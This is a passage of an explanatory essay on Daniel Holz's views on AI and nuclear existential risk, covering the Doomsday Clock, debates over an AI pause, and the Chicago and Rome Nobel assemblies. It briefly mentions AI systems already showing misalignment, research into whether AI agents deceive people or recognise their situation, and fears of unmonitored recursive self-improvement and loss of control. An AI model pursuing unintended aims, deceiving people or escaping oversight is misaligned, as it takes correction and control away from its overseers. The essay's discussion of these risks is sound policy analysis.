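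Shapira's argument also depends on there being no useful warning. The Cuban crisis frightened both governments, and they signed a test-ban treaty within a year. The Morris worm itself was a recoverable mistake. Administrators cleaned it up, and the US government soon funded the first computer emergency response team. AI might likewise produce a series of smaller failures that people could learn from. It would be as different as Shapira thinks only if an irreversible mistake came before people had learned enough from the earlier ones.

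The comparison also depends on timing, because a small yearly risk accumulates until it equals a large one that people face once. At 1 percent a year, the cumulative chance of nuclear war reaches 20 percent, the top of Holz's range for AI, in about 22 years, and Shapira's 50 percent in about 69. The case for putting AI first is therefore much stronger if superintelligence is a few years away than if it is several decades away, and Holz says nobody knows how far away it is.

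### Misalignment and the Clock statement

Shapira found misalignment missing from the Clock statement. The term refers to an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend. Holz replied that the board certainly discusses misalignment and that some AI systems already show it. "We may not explicitly list it", he said, but it was one of the reasons for the board's growing concern about AI.

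Shapira is right about the 2026 text. Neither the main statement nor the technology section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), mentions misalignment or loss of control. The closest passage is a warning that relying too heavily on "black-box systems" in nuclear decisions could be a serious danger even if a human makes the final choice. This concern is about people trusting a machine they don't understand, and it would apply even if the machine had no aims of its own.

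Holz argued that the alignment problem underlies the board's calls for regulation and guardrails. The board criticised the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety and noted American pressure on the European Union to weaken its AI law. But the list of actions at the end of the main statement contains only two requests about AI, and governments could meet both without addressing misalignment. One is for measures against the use of AI to create biological threats, and the other is for talks on its use by armed forces, especially in nuclear command and control.

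Holz also pointed to the board's reluctance to forecast. This defence is weaker because the same statement devotes a paragraph to mirror life, which nobody has made. And if some AI systems already show misalignment, as Holz says, the board could mention it without forecasting.

The board had come a little closer two years earlier, when it wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2024 statement, *A moment of historic danger*, that "bad human decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems" could pose existential threats. A few weeks later, in the clip that Shapira played, Bronson said the board was not yet convinced that AI was more than "a tool that individuals still have control over". That doubt is compatible with the 2024 statement.

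Shapira objected that "not yet convinced" treats belief as all or nothing, when a Bayesian would give a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of AI is not convinced that it will happen, but is still worried about it. Holz called the criticism fair. In Bronson's defence, Holz said that the field had moved quickly, that Holz's own number would probably have been different five years earlier, and that Bronson would accept that there was some chance of a very bad outcome. Holz also cited the limits of a single number. Those limits explain why the Clock can't show doubt about AI, but the written statement could have included a sentence on misalignment.

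At least one board member has gone much further in public. Jon Wolfsthal endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation. Holz told Shapira that this was consistent with the Clock statement because both call on governments to act. The calls for action are similar, but the board wrote nothing like "almost certainly", and Holz's own figure of 10 to 20 percent is much lower.

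Outside the board, a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* found that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI both threaten human extinction this century, with a low likelihood but apocalyptic harm, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Malicious use means people deliberately doing harm with AI, so the finding is closer to the board's published concerns than to Shapira's. It doesn't directly contradict Holz's higher numbers, because it is about extinction and "low" could mean 1 percent or 10 percent.

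## What Holz asks of governments and scientists

Holz sees failing cooperation as the shared cause of all the dangers. He told Shapira that dealing with any of them takes international engagement and working institutions, which governments are now tearing apart. The risks are therefore growing while the ability to handle them shrinks, which he called a "perfect storm".

The board made the same argument in its 2026 statement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China vary in how autocratic they are, but all favour competition over diplomacy. It called the rise of nationalistic autocracy a "threat accelerant" because it gets in the way of agreements and makes leaders less accountable, but did not count it as an existential threat in itself.

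This is most convincing where one party's restraint achieves little unless others follow. An AI company that stops to test its system falls behind its rivals and is still exposed to whatever they build. A ban on mirror life in most countries gives little protection if a laboratory elsewhere makes a cell that spreads.

Climate change fits less well. Holz told Frazier and colleagues that solar power is now so cheap in many places that a country acting only in its short-term interests would still switch to renewables, and that special interests and domestic politics stand in the way. If he is right, a government could do a great deal without waiting for its rivals, though it would still suffer from their emissions. The US government could also reverse the decline of American public health, the board's most immediate biological worry, by itself.

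### The board's requests and Holz's own

The board made two modest requests about AI. It asked for talks between the United States, Russia and China on guidelines for the military use of AI, and for measures against AI-made biological threats. Such talks don't commit anyone to a limit, and the board asked nothing directly of the companies that build the most capable systems.

Speaking personally, Holz told Shapira that many leaders of AI companies acknowledge the risks in private but have decided that they are worth taking. He doubts that the people with the most to gain should decide what level of risk is acceptable. He thinks the public and policymakers can reasonably ask for assurances, and that the companies bear some responsibility for what they produce. Some company leaders say they would welcome regulation if it applied everywhere, which is easy to say if they expect global agreement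 to fail. Holz accepts that agreement and verification would be hard but thinks governments should try anyway.

Holz is much vaguer about what the rules should contain. Asked for a solution, Holz could not point to one thing that would make everything fine, but mentioned New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of advanced AI, similar efforts in California, and European regulation. Holz didn't say how much any of these would help. According to Holz, a former XLab student played a major role in getting the New York bill passed.

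### A pause and nuclear abolition

Shapira wanted governments either to pause AI development or to prepare for a pause. Holz had "no problem with a pause" and thought it would probably be better for the world, but he was less sure that it was "the place to put all our chips".

Holz compares a pause in AI development to the abolition of nuclear weapons. As long as nuclear weapons exist, somebody may use them, so the goal is to have none. Many people and governments share that goal, but abolishing the weapons within a year seems unlikely. Arms control offers limits that rivals might accept sooner. Its critics reply that no arrangement short of zero is stable, and that looking for one may keep the world from ever reaching zero. Holz thinks a pause would also be good, but that enormous investments and hostile governments make it hard to achieve. He therefore thinks people should also plan for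 development to continue, with regulation and much more spending on safety research.

The analogy probably makes a pause look harder than it is. Abolition would require governments to give up weapons they already own and rely on, while a pause would only require companies not to build the next system. They could keep selling their current ones. A pause is closer to the moratorium on explosive nuclear tests, which countries have observed without giving up their weapons. But a nuclear explosion is easy to detect from far away, whereas training a new AI model can look like any other work in a data centre.

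The analogy also depends on partial success being worthwhile. Nuclear arms control clearly was, because it helped cut arsenals by tens of thousands of weapons even though it never eliminated them. Partial limits on military AI would be worthwhile too, because keeping any one system out of nuclear command removes a source of error. But if one uncontrollable system is enough to end civilization, as Shapira fears, rules that restrain every company except one may achieve very little.

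### Could gradual measures come too late?

Shapira replied to Holz that improving cooperation a little every year would not be enough. Shapira put the chance of superintelligence at about 50 percent within ten years, and at a single-digit percentage by the following month.

Suppose effective international rules would take five years (an invented figure). If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance is the same every month, there is about a 29 percent chance that it arrives before the rules. If the monthly chance is 2 percent, that figure is about 70 percent (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Either figure is high enough to justify preparing for a pause now, even for someone who doubts a pause will happen. Holz agreed with Shapira that such preparations were common sense.

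Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much the same thing in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause. One version of the list had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, put the number at more than 1,300.

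The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of their models, and that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed it within nine hours. Earlier in the year, Holz had cited the huge investments in AI as a reason to doubt that a pause was achievable. The CEOs' support suggested that a slowdown might be easier to get than Holz had thought.

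But none of them had stopped building. Berkowitz noted that it was still unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant, or would follow through. Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead were six months, a slowdown could add at most six months unless China joined in. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

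Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, reported in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) that Amodei had also promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside Anthropic, and that Altman quickly followed. Tang still thought international cooperation was needed on top of such voluntary pledges.

These calls support Shapira's view on urgency, because people who build the systems now say they may need to slow down and lack the means to do it. They also support Holz's view that cooperation is the hard part. Holz's objection to company leaders deciding how much risk is acceptable still applies if they decide how long a slowdown should last.

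### The assemblies in Chicago and Rome

Holz has also tried to put specific requests to governments with the help of Nobel laureates. XLab ran the first Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025, 80 years after the first atomic bomb test. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met there and set out their requests in *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Holz told Shapira that the organisers had since presented the recommendations to the United Nations and would do so again.

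The second assembly met at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo and finished at Rome's City Hall on 16 July 2026. Clarke counted more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nuclear researchers and religious leaders. The organisers wrote that the century's great challenges "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation", as Holz also argues. Over a dozen laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026).

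| Subject | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Meaningful human control and more time for decisions | A treaty against "reckless integration"; no automated final decision to launch |
| AI development | Talks on its scientific, legal and military implications | Shared mechanisms that would allow a coordinated slowdown |
| AI companies | No specific request | Publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability |
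| Nuclear weapons | Talks on a successor to New START, no explosive tests, two people for any decision to use them | Talks on eliminating them within an agreed time, lower alert levels, longer decision times |

The Chicago participants gave AI one paragraph. They wrote that nuclear war was the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". A year later the Rome participants described an "equally dangerous AI race" and wanted governments and companies to restrain it. They also opposed fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, unless someone can monitor and stop it.

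Chicago's two-person rule would address Holz's complaint that certain leaders can each order a launch alone. It works best if the two people judge independently. If each had a 10 percent chance of approving a mistaken launch, the chance that both would approve it would then be 1 percent. But if both saw the same false report from an AI system, they could easily make the same mistake, and the chance might stay close to 10 percent. Both assemblies wanted more time to check information, which would help with that problem.

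Some of the wording in the Rome Declaration would be easy to evade. No government will describe its own use of AI in nuclear command as reckless, so a treaty would have to specify which uses it bans. The declaration also doesn't specify who would decide whether a company can halt a self-improving system. Clarke quoted Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who called the declaration a useful starting point but said governments still had to turn its principles into rules.

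Holz told the signing session in Rome that the danger was unprecedented but that people could do plenty to make themselves safer from both nuclear weapons and AI, according to ICN's Catholic press report *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. At the press conference that day, Holz was blunter, describing AI as "a technology we do not understand" that was developing faster than humans could comprehend.

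### What the scientists of 1945 foresaw

Holz often compares today's AI researchers with the scientists who built the atomic bomb. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and it had very few. But the scientists who founded the Bulletin expected other countries to build their own. They also expected an arms race and far more powerful fusion weapons, and feared that these would lead to a third world war. Holz told Frazier and colleagues that all of this had happened except the world war.

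Holz takes this as a reason to listen when people who know a technology well are frightened of it. AI offers some early support for this view, since researchers predicted problems with misalignment before such systems existed, and Holz told Shapira that some of those problems were now beginning to appear. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026 Holz again compared AI, as a new and extraordinarily powerful technology, with the power of the atom.

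The precedent is good evidence that experts can foresee what a technology will do and how rivals will compete over it. It is weaker evidence that they can foresee catastrophe, because the catastrophe is the only item on the list that has not happened. It is also a single case, famous partly because the warnings came true. Judging how far to trust alarmed experts would require also counting the times they were wrong.

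The scientists of 1945 also understood their subject well enough to work out from physics that a fusion bomb was probably possible, whereas Holz says people do not understand AI. This lack of understanding is a reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, including reassuring ones.

凤凰网 pointed out other differences that affect what governments can do. A secret government project produced the bomb, while private companies lead AI development, and AI spreads much faster. AI also has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear technology. Copying arms control would therefore not be enough, because a treaty between governments would also have to bind companies.

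The story also has a less comfortable lesson, since the scientists saw the arms race coming and warned people about it, but it happened anyway.

### XLab and "Are We Doomed?"

Holz founded XLab because students kept asking how to work on these dangers and he had no good answer. The Bulletin is not a research unit, and a university department usually covers only one of the subjects involved. A student could become a climate expert in geophysics, for example, but would find it harder to study how climate change might lead to a political crisis.

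The lab's main programme is a ten-week summer research fellowship. Holz said in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that more than 100 students from around the world had taken part since 2022. They choose their own projects and work with mentors, mostly faculty members. Past fellows have studied how to deter an Iran capable of making nuclear weapons, how to monitor pandemics through wastewater, and whether AI agents deceive people or recognise the situation they are in.

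Other students work on projects during the year. One group is improving models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Another is trying to reproduce published results on AI and AI safety, and has failed to replicate some of them. Holz says the field is very young and lacks peer review. Some of the evidence behind alarming or reassuring claims about AI may not hold up, which matters for Holz's own case.

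A third project uses AI tools to map the world's AI data centres. The map could show where companies are developing AI, and perhaps help people check whether a slowdown was real. Holz pointed out that it could also be a target list for a country that wanted to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If data centres get their own small nuclear reactors, as some people expect, attacking one could be even more dangerous.

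Holz hopes the undergraduate course "Are We Doomed?" will grow into a minor or a major in existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has given a guest lecture in the course. Frazier taught XLab's fellows about emergency powers. Holz eventually wants existential risk to become an academic discipline, with departments at many universities. The University of Cambridge already has a master's course, whose first class had about 30 students from 14 countries.

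A new discipline takes decades to build, but Holz says the worst dangers from AI might be only a few years away. The fellowship is more useful on that timescale because some of its students go straight into AI safety work or government. He also says people at the US State Department have told XLab they badly need graduates with this kind of broad training. One of XLab's funders is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, so the lab is not an impartial judge of how large those risks are.

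### What scientists and citizens should do

Holz told Physics Today that physicists have "a moral responsibility to engage with potentially catastrophic risks" arising from scientific progress. He also thinks cosmologists may have a particular sense of how fragile humanity is, because they are used to the size and age of the universe.

The duty was easier to explain in 1945, when physicists had made the weapon and knew things about it that the public did not. An astrophysicist has no such inside knowledge of AI. Holz admitted to Shapira having much less expertise in the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, than in some other subjects. A physicist can still help estimate risks, bring experts together and train students, which is mostly what Holz does. But this work gives no special authority to Holz's estimate of 10 to 20 percent for loss of control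 of AI.

Holz advises everyone else to stay informed, talk to friends and neighbours, vote and contact elected representatives, who Holz said almost never get calls about nuclear war or AI. Holz also advises people to use whatever skills they have. An artist can make art about the dangers, and a lawyer can work on the legal questions. When Shapira suggested voting for international coordination on an AI pause, Holz called it a great idea and added other causes: renewing New START, not restarting nuclear tests, preparing for pandemics and moving away from fossil fuels.

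Holz's remark about representatives soon looked outdated on AI. By September 2026, Berkowitz reported, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on the threat. With midterm elections 51 days away, they also saw a political advantage in acting.

### Do repeated warnings wear off?

The obvious objection is that people stop listening to warnings that never end. Every January brings another announcement that the danger is extreme.

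The board began its 2026 statement by recalling the previous year's warning and complaining that the major powers had become more aggressive instead of heeding it. Holz told Frazier and colleagues in December 2024 that people still seemed "relatively blasé" about the growing risks, after almost five years with the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight or closer. Neither observation proves that the warnings numbed anyone, because leaders may have had other reasons to ignore them and the public might have been even less concerned without the Clock. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people through several announcements and see whether their concern or willingness to act declined.

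The reaction to AI in September 2026 suggests that people do not inevitably grow numb. Tang noted that claims about AI killing everyone were not new in AI circles, and in 2023 had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Tang thought the latest warning spread because safety researchers inside the companies publicly supported it.

Who gave the warning mattered in Rome as well. In Religion Watch's *On/File*, the Nobel physics laureate Brian Schmidt estimated that a scientist like him might reach a million people, while the Pope could reach two billion. If Tang and Schmidt are right, Holz may achieve more by finding new people to give the warning than by moving the Clock a few seconds closer to midnight.
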